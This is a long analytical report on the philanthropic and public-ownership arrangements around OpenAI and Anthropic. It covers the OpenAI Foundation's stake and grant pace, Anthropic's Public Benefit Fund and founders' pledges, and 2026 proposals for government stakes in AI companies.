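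Whether the nonprofit made a good bargain depends on how likely the company was to become extremely valuable. Suppose it will be worth either $1 trillion or $10 trillion. With caps of $4 trillion, the old terms are worth more on average if the chance of the higher value is above about 7%. With caps of $1 trillion, the threshold is 4%. The old terms would also have paid the most if AI companies earned enormous sums, which is probably when AI would displace the most workers.

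The best argument for the new terms is that the cap would have made the company smaller. If investors had refused to fund a capped company, OpenAI might have fallen behind its rivals. If it were worth $10 trillion with ordinary shares but only $5 trillion with caps of $4 trillion, the nonprofit would get $3 trillion under the new terms and $1 trillion under the old ones. Outsiders can't check whether the cap would have held the company back, and the investors who made the argument stood to gain from it. The new terms also give the foundation valuable shares that it can sell, whereas its old right to profits above the cap might have paid nothing for decades.

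The foundation's percentage stake has probably fallen already. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain calculates that if all the money bought new shares, dilution cut the foundation's stake to 22.3%. The smaller stake was worth about $190 billion, more than before.

### What the foundation has pledged, approved and paid

OpenAI's nonprofit gave away little before the restructuring. Its tax filings list $2.6 million in grants for 2023 and $7.6 million for 2024. In 2025 the total rose to about $41 million, according to EconoTimes. Almost all of this must have come from one round of grants that December, when the foundation awarded $40.5 million to 208 American nonprofits, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025).

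The $41 million was about 0.025% of the $167 billion in assets the foundation reported at year-end. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the foundation had held the new shares for only two months.

On the day of the restructuring, Bret Taylor, the chairman of both boards, committed the foundation to spending a far larger sum, $25 billion, on curing diseases and on "AI resilience", meaning technical work to reduce the risks of AI (*Built to benefit everyone*, 2025). He gave no deadline. In March 2026, Taylor added in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, including early spending from the $25 billion.

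The foundation has kept to that schedule so far. 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026) reports that the foundation approved $1 billion in grants in the eight months to December 2026 and had already paid out several hundred million dollars. The article attributes the tax filing to the New York Times.

| Promise | Amount | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First People-First AI Fund, 2025 | $50 million | All awarded, in two rounds |
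| Health and AI resilience, October 2025 | $25 billion | No deadline, and no separate total for grants |
| All programmes, March 2026 | At least $1 billion within a year | $1 billion approved and several hundred million dollars paid |
| Second People-First AI Fund, 2026 | $50 million | All awarded, to 163 nonprofits |

The People-First AI Fund makes grants to local charities. A $9.5 million round in June 2026 completed the first fund (Inside Philanthropy, 2026). If the foundation spent $1 billion a year, all of it towards the $25 billion it promised, it would take 25 years to keep that promise. At the company's March valuation, $25 billion was only about 13% of the value of the foundation's shares in the company.

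### How much is for workers

The foundation has not published how much it will spend in total on people who lose their jobs to AI. The $25 billion commitment does not cover them. In his March note, Taylor named "jobs and economic impact" as one of four areas for the $1 billion and promised "substantial resources" for it, after discussions with unions, economists and small businesses, but he gave no figure. By the autumn, the OpenAI Foundation's home page listed three priority programmes, for life sciences, AI resilience and civil society, but none for jobs.

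Some money goes to helping people find or keep work. The December 2025 grants paid for technology training for young people, among other things, and in June 2026 the foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. The second People-First fund, however, prioritizes community services, the arts and local journalism, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).

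Even if the foundation spent a quarter of its current $1 billion budget on displaced workers, the $250 million could replace a $40,000 salary for only 6,250 people for one year. Spending the money on retraining would help more people, if the retraining worked. Not For Private Gain warns that OpenAI could prefer courses that teach people to use ChatGPT, which would bring the company customers. The People-First grants avoid this problem because they let charities use any AI product or none.

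The foundation's $10 million gift to RAISE US may have replaced money that OpenAI's company would have given itself. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft also became founding partners, and they appear to have paid with company money. If OpenAI's company would have done the same, the foundation's gift added nothing to social spending and saved the company's shareholders $10 million. The same concern applies to OpenAI's proposal that AI companies give the government some of their shares, since OpenAI has not ruled out taking its contribution from the foundation.

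### Why no law requires it to spend more

American law requires a private foundation, which typically gets its money from one family or company, to pay out about 5% of its assets each year. The rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation, which is legally a public charity despite its name. After commentators suggested that the restructuring had changed the nonprofit's status, the legal scholar Ellen Aprill explained in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* why it still qualifies as a public charity.

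This status greatly affects how much the foundation has to spend. Five per cent of $167 billion is $8.35 billion a year, more than eight times what it approved in the eight months to December 2026. A private foundation and its insiders also generally may not together own more than 20% of a company's voting shares, so the OpenAI Foundation might have had to sell some of its stake if it were one.

### Shares it has not sold

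Nearly all of the foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, which do not trade on a stock exchange. In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially to go public, and *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that the company plans to sell shares in 2027. Until then, the foundation has to find private buyers or raise cash some other way.

This explains only part of the slow start. At the year-end value, the foundation could have raised $1 billion by selling less than 1% of its shares, and $8.35 billion by selling 6%. OpenAI's $122 billion funding round in March showed that private investors wanted the shares. If the foundation had sold 5% of its holding to those investors at the same price, it would have received about $9.5 billion, or 8% of what they spent. The company would then have raised that much less, unless the investors had put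 in more.

The foundation may also have good reasons to keep its shares. If their value rises quickly, it will have more to give later. Keeping them preserves its voting power, which matters because shareholders can remove a company director by a two-thirds vote. While the foundation holds 26% of the votes, removing a director it supports requires about 90% of the remaining votes. If it held only 10%, that would require 74%.

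On the other hand, a charity that keeps nearly all its money in one company takes a large risk. OpenAI is still making heavy losses, and EconoTimes reports that its annualized revenue was about $50 billion in November 2026, no higher than two months earlier. If the shares lost half their value, the foundation would lose far more than it has ever paid out. The coalition of nonprofits wants the foundation to diversify for this reason.

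### Who decides

The foundation's directors decide how fast it sells its shares and spends the money, and in early September 2026 nine of the ten also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor, for example, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.

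Directors who sit on both boards have a duty to the public through the charity, but they also have to consider the company's shareholders, who might not want a large block of shares to reach the market while OpenAI is raising money. Neither board loses anything when a grant goes unpaid, and these directors may find it easy to believe that waiting is best for everyone. Orson Aguilar, a leader of the nonprofit coalition, asked whether the organisation was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

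The attorneys general foresaw this problem, so they required a second director who serves only the foundation. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the foundation's board on September 9, 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline. His appointment satisfies the condition if he stays off the company's board. Even then, directors who sit on both boards would have a large majority.

### The foundation's defence

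Taylor has responded to complaints about the pace by saying that the work "is just beginning" and that the foundation is expanding quickly. The foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, including Jacob Trefethen, who had overseen more than $500 million in science and health grants at another funder, and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI. As of September, it still had no chief executive.

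New foundations need time to choose good projects. The grants of December 2025 averaged about $195,000. At that size, the foundation would have to make more than 5,000 grants to spend $1 billion and about 43,000 to spend $8.35 billion. But it could make far larger grants or pay experienced charities to distribute the money. In the first round, a network of community groups that belongs to the coalition criticising OpenAI received $450,000 after a fairly light application and could spend it as it liked.

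The increase from $41 million in 2025 to several hundred million dollars in 2026 supports Taylor's account. Inexperience will be a weaker excuse each year, and a public listing would make the shares much easier to sell. If the foundation is still approving $1 billion a year in 2028, with a full staff and shares it can sell on any trading day, the most likely explanation would be that its directors prefer to keep the shares.

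## Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund and its founders' pledges

In October 2026, a month before its initial public offering, Anthropic announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund and committed 5% of its shares to it. These were worth about $70 billion at the price investors paid in November. The fund is a subsidiary that Anthropic controls, whereas OpenAI gave the shares it set aside to benefit the public to a separate charity. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away more than this from their own holdings, but these pledges are not binding.

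### What Anthropic put into the fund

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published on October 18, said the 5% contribution still needed stockholder approval. Eight days later, the company filed its plans to sell shares and disclosed that it had already made the contribution. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) compares the two documents and finds no mention of a vote in the filing.

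The final prospectus puts the contribution at 846,840,960 shares, according to 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出* (2026), a Japanese news report. That was 5% of Anthropic's shares on June 30, counting those it might have to issue later, for example to staff with stock options. At the offer price of $83, the contributed shares were worth $70.3 billion, or about 4.7% of the company's $1.5 trillion valuation. The percentage fell partly because Anthropic issued 1.4 billion new shares in its November sales, according to its closing announcement (Anthropic, 2026). Each $1 change in the share price changes the fund's value by almost $850 million.

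The public gains nothing while the fund keeps its shares. Suppose a company has 100 shares, of which investors hold 95 and a wholly owned subsidiary holds five. An investor with 19 shares effectively owns 20% of the company (19/95), because the subsidiary's shares belong indirectly to her and the other investors. If the subsidiary gives its five shares to a food bank, her stake falls to 19%. Shareholders pay for the gift through this dilution. If the subsidiary sells the five shares instead, the company has more cash, and shareholders bear the cost only when the company gives that cash away.

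The transfer therefore binds Anthropic much less than a gift to an outside charity would. A company can usually issue new shares and donate them whenever its board likes, so setting shares aside in a subsidiary changes little. The owner of a subsidiary can also normally change its rules or take back its assets. Anthropic has promised to publish more about the fund's governance in the coming months, and those rules could make the commitment much stronger.

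### How the stake could grow

The board may add up to 2% more each time the share price passes a milestone 50% above the last one. The first is $124.50, followed by $186.75, $280.13, $420.19 and $630.28. The shares must have closed above the milestone on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, which takes more than four months. Their average closing price over the last ten days before the addition must also be above it.

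Anthropic calculates each 2% from the number of shares before the addition, so the fund's stake grows by slightly less than two percentage points. Other owners start with 95%, and each addition divides their portion by 1.02. After *n* additions, the fund's largest possible stake is

1 − 0.95/1.02ⁿ,

if it has given nothing away and Anthropic has issued no other shares.

| Share price | Milestones passed | Stake if each addition were a full 2 points | Stake after counting the new shares |
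|---|---|---|---|
| $83 (offer price) | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| $166 (double) | 1 | 7% | 6.9% |
| $415 (fivefold) | 3 | 11% | 10.5% |
| $830 (tenfold) | 5 | 15% | 14.0% |

In practice the percentages would be lower, because Anthropic will keep issuing shares to staff and perhaps to investors. Even so, at $415 a share, the fund could hold roughly $800 billion.

The milestones do not require extraordinary success, since a share price that rose by 10% a year would pass one about every four years. The additions would cost other shareholders little compared with their gains. Someone whose shares had risen by 50% would still be 47% ahead after a 2% addition, even if the fund gave all the new shares away at once.

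This schedule can add to the fund long before the Windfall Clause would require large payments. It also improves on the fixed sums that Tencent and the dockworkers' employers promised, because the fund's value rises with Anthropic's. If Anthropic prospers by selling AI that replaces workers, the fund will have more money when more people need it. (If a rival's AI replaces them instead, the fund may have less.)

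But the board can decline to make any of the additions. Anthropic said in its announcement that the scheme resembled the escalating share awards technology companies often give their executives, but directed that equity to the public instead. Executives who meet the targets in such awards usually have a contractual right to the shares, whereas the public has no such right here. The commitment problem therefore remains, because each 2% will cost more as the company's value rises and the board will still be free to withhold it.

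### What makes up the "roughly 20%"

Anthropic announced that its new fund and the pledges by its founders and staff together dedicate roughly 20% of its shares to the public good, not counting any later additions. Anthropic has not published a breakdown, but other figures allow an estimate.

Anthropic's founders pledged 80% of their shares when they started the company. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the founders held about 1.69 billion shares in October, so the pledge covers about 1.35 billion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) values them at $112 billion at the offer price.

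Anthropic also matches shares that its employees pledge to charity, and about half of its staff take part. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the company adds three shares for each share that longer-serving employees pledge and one for each share that newer employees pledge. She cites TechCrunch's estimate that, at $95 a share, employees had pledged about $23 billion and Anthropic would add about $53 billion.

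| Part | Approximate portion of the company | What binds the giver |
|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 5% | Anthropic has transferred the shares, but to its own subsidiary |
| Founders' pledges | 8% | No legal obligation |
| Employees' pledges | 1.4% | Depends on the terms of each gift |
| Anthropic's match | 3.3% | A written company plan |
| Later additions to the fund | Up to 2% each, outside the 20% | Nothing, since the board decides each time |

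The first four rows total about 18% of the June share count, close to Anthropic's figure. But more than half of that comes from the founders' and employees' own shares. Those gifts would be personal philanthropy, like Elon Musk's pledge of SpaceX shares, and only the fund and the match would be social spending by the company.

In the filing, Anthropic described the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom. They could use private foundations or donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity that let a donor give assets now and recommend grants later. Donor-advised funds have no annual payout requirement, so a founder could fulfil the pledge years before the money reached anyone in need.

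The founders have one less reason than most to keep their shares, because their control of the company comes mainly from a special share held by a separate company, the Founder LLC. Sataua reports that a founder can remain a member of the LLC after giving away 98% of the ordinary shares he or she held at the public offering. OpenAI's foundation, by contrast, loses votes when it sells shares.

Chief executive Dario Amodei explained the pledge in a January 2026 essay, warning of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". He and the other founders made the promise long before their shares were worth billions, as O'Keefe and colleagues recommend, but they did not make it binding. One early investor, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has gone further. According to Pollard, a spokesperson for Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, said the couple had moved their Anthropic stake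 into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally.

Anthropic has already recorded expenses for the match of $541 million in 2025, about 4% of its operating expenses, and $2.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 6%. It issued 30.6 million matching shares in the first quarter of 2026 and another 28.0 million after September. At the offer price, these were worth about $4.9 billion. They are a small part of what Anthropic may eventually owe under the programme, but much better evidence of giving than shares in a subsidiary.

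The match probably also helps Anthropic recruit. An employee who wants to give away $1 million can direct up to $4 million to charity by working there, which may be worth more to her than a higher salary elsewhere. This resembles Bénabou and Tirole's delegated philanthropy, but the employees choose the causes. Pollard describes global health and animal welfare charities preparing for employees' gifts. Nothing requires employees to support people who have lost their jobs to AI.

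### Who decides what the fund spends

For now, Anthropic's board decides what the fund gives away. Once the board approves a governance structure, the fund's managers will decide. Three of the first four managers will be Anthropic co-founders: Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president; and Jack Clark. The fourth will be Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a charity that works in poorer countries. None of the four represents workers or the public.

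The trust's main power is over the company itself. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes it as a way to commit Anthropic to safety and responsibility while still letting investors earn profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out how it fits with the other owners:

| Class of share | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
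|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | The fund and business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| F | The Founder LLC | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote | No |
| E | Employees other than founders | Certain limited matters | No |

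Zinner explains that the trust elects four of the seven directors and shareholders elect the other three in a general vote. Since the founders hold 50.1% of that vote, they can choose those three without anyone else's support. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. They serve renewable one-year terms and appoint their own successors. In 2026 Anthropic named Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, as a trustee alongside Shah, Richard Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. One of the five positions was then vacant.

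The trust could press for a bigger or more independent fund through the directors it elects. The board controls the fund's spending until the new structure is in place, approves that structure, and decides whether to add more shares. But Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he expects the founders to run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay.

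Outside shareholders cannot force the fund to spend, and the people it might help have even less power. A charity that received shares from the fund would have slightly more, because the fund's Class N shares generally turn into voting Class A shares when an unrelated owner receives them. Now that Anthropic is listed, shareholders who together hold about 24,100 shares, based on the offer price, could sue over the company's duties as a public benefit corporation, but they would probably lose.

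### Why the fund is not a charity

Anthropic set the fund up as a limited liability company (LLC), an ordinary form of private business, instead of a tax-exempt charity. Mark Zuckerberg has used the same form for his philanthropy. Anthropic said it chose this form for flexibility, since an LLC can switch between kinds of giving. The company mentioned large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to "specific populations", and gave AI's effects on workers as an example of a problem that might need bolder action.

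The best argument for an LLC is that it can pay people directly. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that an LLC can make payouts to individuals that a charity could not. Such payouts matter for displaced workers, who may need income more than a training course. If the fund sold 5% of its shares in a year at the offer price, it could pay $40,000 each to about 88,000 people.

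However, the fund does not have to sell any shares. As an LLC, it is also exempt from the 5% payout rule for private foundations, which would require about $3.5 billion a year. Mittendorf also warned that payments outside traditional charity fall into a "gray area", because it is harder to tell whether the public benefits.

An LLC also has to disclose less. Nobody could repeat Bertrand and colleagues' study of corporate foundations on an LLC that kept its recipients private. Anthropic's accounts should show roughly how many shares leave the fund, since shares do not count as outstanding for accounting purposes while the subsidiary holds them, but Anthropic need not name every recipient there. Anthropic has promised not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, though according to Token Runner it did not repeat this promise in the S-1.

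Tax does not explain the choice, because Anthropic gets no deduction for moving shares into its own LLC and can claim one only when the shares reach a public charity. If anything, the deduction gives the company a reason to favour charities over direct payments to workers.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of the AI industry, accused Anthropic of trying to "curry public favor while still holding control and resisting disclosure". Phil Buchanan, who heads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but warned against the "arrogance" of earlier technology billionaires who thought business skill would make them good philanthropists. He recommended giving to existing effective nonprofits, and said he would not get too excited "until I see some evidence of what's actually happening".

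Mittendorf called the announcement "an intention to do things in the future rather than an act now". He said this before Anthropic disclosed that it had transferred the shares, but his description still fits, because Anthropic owns the entity that received them.

### Why announce it before selling shares?

Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, reports that Anthropic announced the pledge ahead of a record share sale, as public reactions to AI grew more negative. Both gave the company a reason to look generous. It could gain goodwill immediately and postpone difficult spending decisions until after the sale.

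The timing also has a more favourable explanation. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies public offerings, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that an early announcement helps investors "know what they're buying". People who bought at $83 knew about the fund. If they expected all of its shares to reach the public, they might have paid about $87 had there been no fund, and the founders' holdings would have been worth roughly $7 billion more. On that assumption, the earlier owners bore most of the cost of the first 5%.

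Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that decisions made for the public's benefit might lower its revenue, raise its expenses and reduce earnings per share. It warned that the share price could fall if charities that received the founders' shares sold many of them. Disclosures like these make it easier for the company to defend its giving later.

The founders' pledges and the employee match came too long before the 2026 share sale to be explained by it. Recruitment and the founders' own beliefs are probably better explanations. Anthropic's motive for the fund is less clear. If it had mainly wanted to bind itself before new investors arrived, it could have given the shares to an independent charity in October. Keeping them in a subsidiary left it free to help workers directly, but also to do very little.

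### What Anthropic has paid so far

The Public Benefit Fund has made no known payments. By late November, when the fund was about five weeks old, Anthropic had not announced when payments would begin. OpenAI's foundation awarded $40.5 million within about two months of receiving its new shares, but it had existed as a nonprofit for a decade.

| Promise | Amount | Progress by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
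| Public Benefit Fund | Shares worth $70.3 billion at the offer price | No known payments and no timetable |
| Founders' pledges | Shares worth about $112 billion at the offer price | No published total for gifts |
| Employee gift match | One or three shares for each share pledged | 58.6 million shares issued in the two periods above |
| San Francisco Foundation | $50 million through 2027 | First $500,000 given to local causes |

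Anthropic pledged the $50 million to a donor-advised fund for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area. The first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter, the charity GLIDE and a firefighters' toy programme. A company spokesperson told TechCrunch that this money did not come from the Public Benefit Fund.

Two other commitments deal more directly with work. Anthropic has promised $200 million to study and address AI's effects on the labour market, and $150 million for Claude Corps, a fellowship programme that sends people near the start of their careers to help nonprofits adopt AI. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the fellows and give at least 400 host organisations $10,000 each, along with free credits for Claude. The cash grants would total at least $4 million, and the credits cost Anthropic less than their list price.

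Together, the $200 million, $150 million and $50 million equal less than 0.6% of the value of the fund's shares. The employee match is much larger. It cost $2.1 billion in nine months, or about 6% of Anthropic's revenue, whereas American companies typically give about 1% of their *profit* to charity. But Anthropic pays the match in shares, and some of these may stay in donor-advised funds for years.

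More of the pledged money should become available in 2027. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until the spring, because of a restriction that lasts up to 180 days after the public offering. The founders' restriction lasts up to a year, though they may be able to sell or donate some shares after about six months.

The founders can start giving without waiting for that. *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each sold about 3.38 million shares in the offering, for roughly $280 million. If the pledge covers those shares, 80% of the proceeds before tax would be about $224 million each, or $1.6 billion in total. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that at least one founder would donate within weeks to Trump Accounts, a federal savings programme for children. He did not say how much,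 and it is unclear whether the gift would count towards the 80%.

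## Shares in AI companies for the public

Under Anthropic's fund and OpenAI's foundation, company insiders largely control the shares meant for the public. During 2026, OpenAI, President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders each suggested that the public should own shares through the government instead. Their proposals ranged from a small donation to half of every large AI company. By early December, no frontier AI developer was publicly known to have given the government any shares.

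### The proposals of 2026

A public wealth fund, also called a sovereign wealth fund, is a government-owned investment fund whose returns go to citizens or public services. In April OpenAI proposed one that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth", but it did not commit to contributing. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls this and the company's other ideas "early and exploratory".

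Sam Altman first pitched the idea of public shares in AI companies to Trump in early 2025, according to Fortune (2026). That February, Trump ordered officials to plan a national wealth fund, though none exists yet. On June 5, 2026, he said that a government stake in AI companies could be "a partnership with the American public", according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026). Companies would donate the shares voluntarily, and industry sources told Fortune (2026) to expect between 1% and 5%. Trump's government already owns parts of several chipmakers and mining companies. It often got these stakes in exchange for federal money that originally came without such a condition, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026).

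Sanders, a left-wing independent from Vermont, announced a far larger plan three days before Trump spoke and introduced it as a bill on June 18. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would cover companies that take in more than $200 million a year from advanced AI models, data centres, AI computing equipment or robotics. Each would have to issue the government enough new shares to give it half of the company. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, as the American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* points out, and would owe the government a matching share for each one it issued later. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from the AI business.

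A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and fill as many board seats as those votes allowed. The president would choose its members from lists supplied by congressional leaders. The new directors could put worker welfare and public safety ahead of the company's financial interests without fear of a lawsuit.

The government would receive half of every class of share. At Anthropic, it would hold as many Class T shares as the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the trust would probably lose its power to choose most of the board alone. The tax would also dilute the stakes developers have already set aside for the public. The OpenAI Foundation's stake would fall from about 22% to 11%, a loss of $95 billion at the company's March valuation.

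Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) says the Financial Times reported in July that Altman had floated the idea of each leading AI company giving the US government a 5% stake. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary. One possibility was to put the shares into children's Trump Accounts.

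| Proposal | Stake | Source of shares | Votes | Use of returns | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund, April | No figure | Donations by AI companies | Not specified | Possible payments to citizens | An idea for discussion |
| Trump's government stakes, June | No official figure, 1% to 5% reported | Voluntary donations | Not specified | Possible payments to households | No published terms |
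| Sanders's bill, June | 50% | New shares, required by law | Full votes and board seats | Payments to the public, health care, education, housing | In committee |
| OpenAI's offer to the government, July | 5% of each leading company | Voluntary donations | Not specified | Payments to citizens, or shares in Trump Accounts | No announced deal |

BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) listed only one sponsor for Sanders's bill and recorded its referral to the Senate Finance Committee. Roll Call (2026) considered the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. It will lapse on January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it.

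The White House had released no details of its own plan by July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). Semafor expects that a government stake will probably never happen, and reports that AI companies oppose the idea when asked. The main developments since October have not involved the government. Anthropic put 5% of its shares, the percentage Altman had reportedly suggested, into a fund it controls, and Elon Musk promised to give SpaceX shares directly to children.

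### What each American would receive

The yearly payment to each person is

stake × value of the companies × payout rate / population.

Sanders's fund would pay out 5% of its value each year. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, estimates that the fund would start with $7 trillion, so the companies it covers would be worth $14 trillion in total. The table divides the same 5% payout among about 342 million US residents. It values OpenAI at the price set in its March funding round and Anthropic at the price of its November share sale.

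| Companies included | Combined value | Yearly payment from a 5% stake | Yearly payment from a 50% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $852 billion | $6 | $62 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | $2.35 trillion | $17 | $172 |
| All companies in Sanders's estimate | $14 trillion | $102 | $1,023 |

The last row matches the "more than $1,000" that Sanders's office advertises, but much more than frontier AI developers goes into that figure, because the bill also covers makers of chips and robots. The figure also assumes that the tax would not lower companies' value. It probably would, because investors would pay less for a company whose directors could put other goals ahead of profit.

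Sanders's office says that if AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the losses and the government would not. This is misleading. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, so it could not lose money it had invested, but its half of the companies would still lose value. If share prices halved, the $1,023 would become $512.

Dividing the money equally also leaves very little for people who lose their jobs. A clerk who used to earn $40,000 would receive $102 a year from the 5% stake in all these companies, and so would the engineers who built the AI. If the government instead spent that stake's $35 billion a year only on displaced workers, it could pay 875,000 of them $40,000 a year, or 8.75 million with the 50% stake.

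### If the companies pay no dividends

All these sums assume that the fund can turn 5% of its value into cash every year. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems close to paying dividends. According to Fortune (2026), Sanders's plan left several questions open, including how the government would earn income from its shares.

A fund that receives no dividends can sell shares. If it sold 5% of its holding every year, it could make the payments in the table from the start, but after ten years it would have only 60% of its original shares. A 50% stake would shrink to 30%, and a 5% stake to 3%. The payments would stay constant only if the share price rose by about 5.3% a year.

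Under Sanders's bill, no payment from the fund shall "require the sale" of its shares, so the commission could keep them all. If it did and the companies paid no dividends, each American would receive nothing, however valuable the fund became. Congress would also have to approve the spending.

Dividends from companies that already pay them would not close much of the gap. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta paid $34 billion in dividends in their 2024 financial years. Half of that is $17 billion, or $50 for each US resident, and 5% is $5 each. Their buybacks are much larger but bring cash only to shareholders who sell.

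The commission could use its votes to press for bigger dividends. At a profitable company, this would leave less to spend on data centres and training. An unprofitable company such as OpenAI would have to raise the cash from new investors, who would want shares in return. The Treasury could borrow money and pay citizens immediately, but taxpayers would owe the debt even if the shares never produced enough cash to repay it.

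### Why OpenAI would offer shares

Altman has argued that a financial stake is the best way to share AI's gains with the public, according to a Financial Times report quoted in the blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*. He may well believe this, since he was pitching the idea more than a year before Sanders announced his plan. But OpenAI also has commercial reasons to offer shares.

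One reason to donate 5% of OpenAI would be to pre-empt a larger levy. If the government took half of the company, existing shareholders would lose ten times as much as they would by donating 5%, so the donation would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of such a levy by about ten percentage points. OpenAI had little reason to fear a 50% levy from this Congress. It could more reasonably fear one from a later Congress if many people had lost their jobs, and it also has to worry about ordinary regulation.

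Axios points out that a government with shares in OpenAI would have a vested interest when it decided whether to limit the release of one of the company's models. If a delay cut OpenAI's value by 10%, or $85 billion, a 5% stake would lose about $4.3 billion. That loss is small for the federal budget, but a falling share price is easy to see, and families with OpenAI shares in their children's accounts might complain to Congress. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman suspects that AI companies want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own failure to make a profit.

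The free-rider problem explains why Altman wanted every leading company to take part. In a hypothetical example, five companies are each worth as much as OpenAI and face the same risk of a 50% levy. Each company that donates 5% of its shares lowers that risk for all five by three percentage points. If only OpenAI donates, its shareholders give up $43 billion and avoid about $13 billion in expected losses. If all five donate, the risk falls by 15 points and OpenAI's shareholders avoid about $64 billion in expected losses, which is $21 billion more than they give up.

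A common levy would also protect OpenAI's ability to raise money, since investors could not avoid the cost by funding a rival. Rivals might lose more than OpenAI would. At its November share price, Anthropic would give up $75 billion, compared with OpenAI's $43 billion. A company like Alphabet would give up part of its search and advertising business as well as its AI business, unless the stake covered only AI.

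However, rivals who are asked to join can refuse, and each would still gain by leaving the donations to others. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) described Anthropic as "sitting it out" in June. Sanders's summary of his bill quotes an earlier Anthropic proposal for national wealth funds with stakes in AI, so the company was not opposed to public ownership in general. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also suggested taxing "relevant companies" to pay people a basic income.

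The government could keep companies in a voluntary scheme by dealing with each one separately, because it controls contracts, permits and export licences that they all want. Semafor suggests that export controls on Anthropic could become a step towards a public stake. A donation made under such pressure would not really be voluntary, but it would solve the free-rider problem.

### The government as owner and regulator

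The best argument for shares is that, like Anthropic's fund, they gain value as the companies succeed, which is when more displaced workers may need the money. If the companies in Sanders's estimate grew in value from $14 trillion to $140 trillion, a 5% stake could pay each person about $1,020 a year without any new negotiation.

*OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* objects that the offer is either based on hype or nowhere near enough to cover the damage. The objection largely holds for anyone who loses a job, since even $1,020 is a small part of a salary. But most people would keep their jobs for at least some time, and the payment would be a gain for them. The objection is therefore a better argument for a larger stake, or for directing the money to displaced workers, than for refusing the shares.

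Regulation is a more serious difficulty. A small stake without votes would give officials a reason to protect AI companies but no new power over them. Sanders wants the government to have a 50% stake with votes, which would give it a great deal of power, so that it can block decisions that would harm the public. But if the commission slowed down AI for safety, it would probably also reduce the payments to citizens, and a future president might choose commissioners who cared more about the payments than about safety. Axios reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposes government stakes partly because of what Democrats might do with them.

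The American Action Forum, a group that favours free markets, worries that companies could use the government's seat on their boards to win contracts or obtain rules that keep out competitors. It also objects to one owner holding shares in every rival. If OpenAI cut its prices and took customers from Anthropic, a fund that owned half of both would gain on one and lose on the other, and lower prices would reduce their combined profit. Yet cheaper AI may be worth more to the public than the dividends. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating competitors, but its directors would pursue the same goals at every company. A fund that owned only 5% of each company would have little influence over prices.

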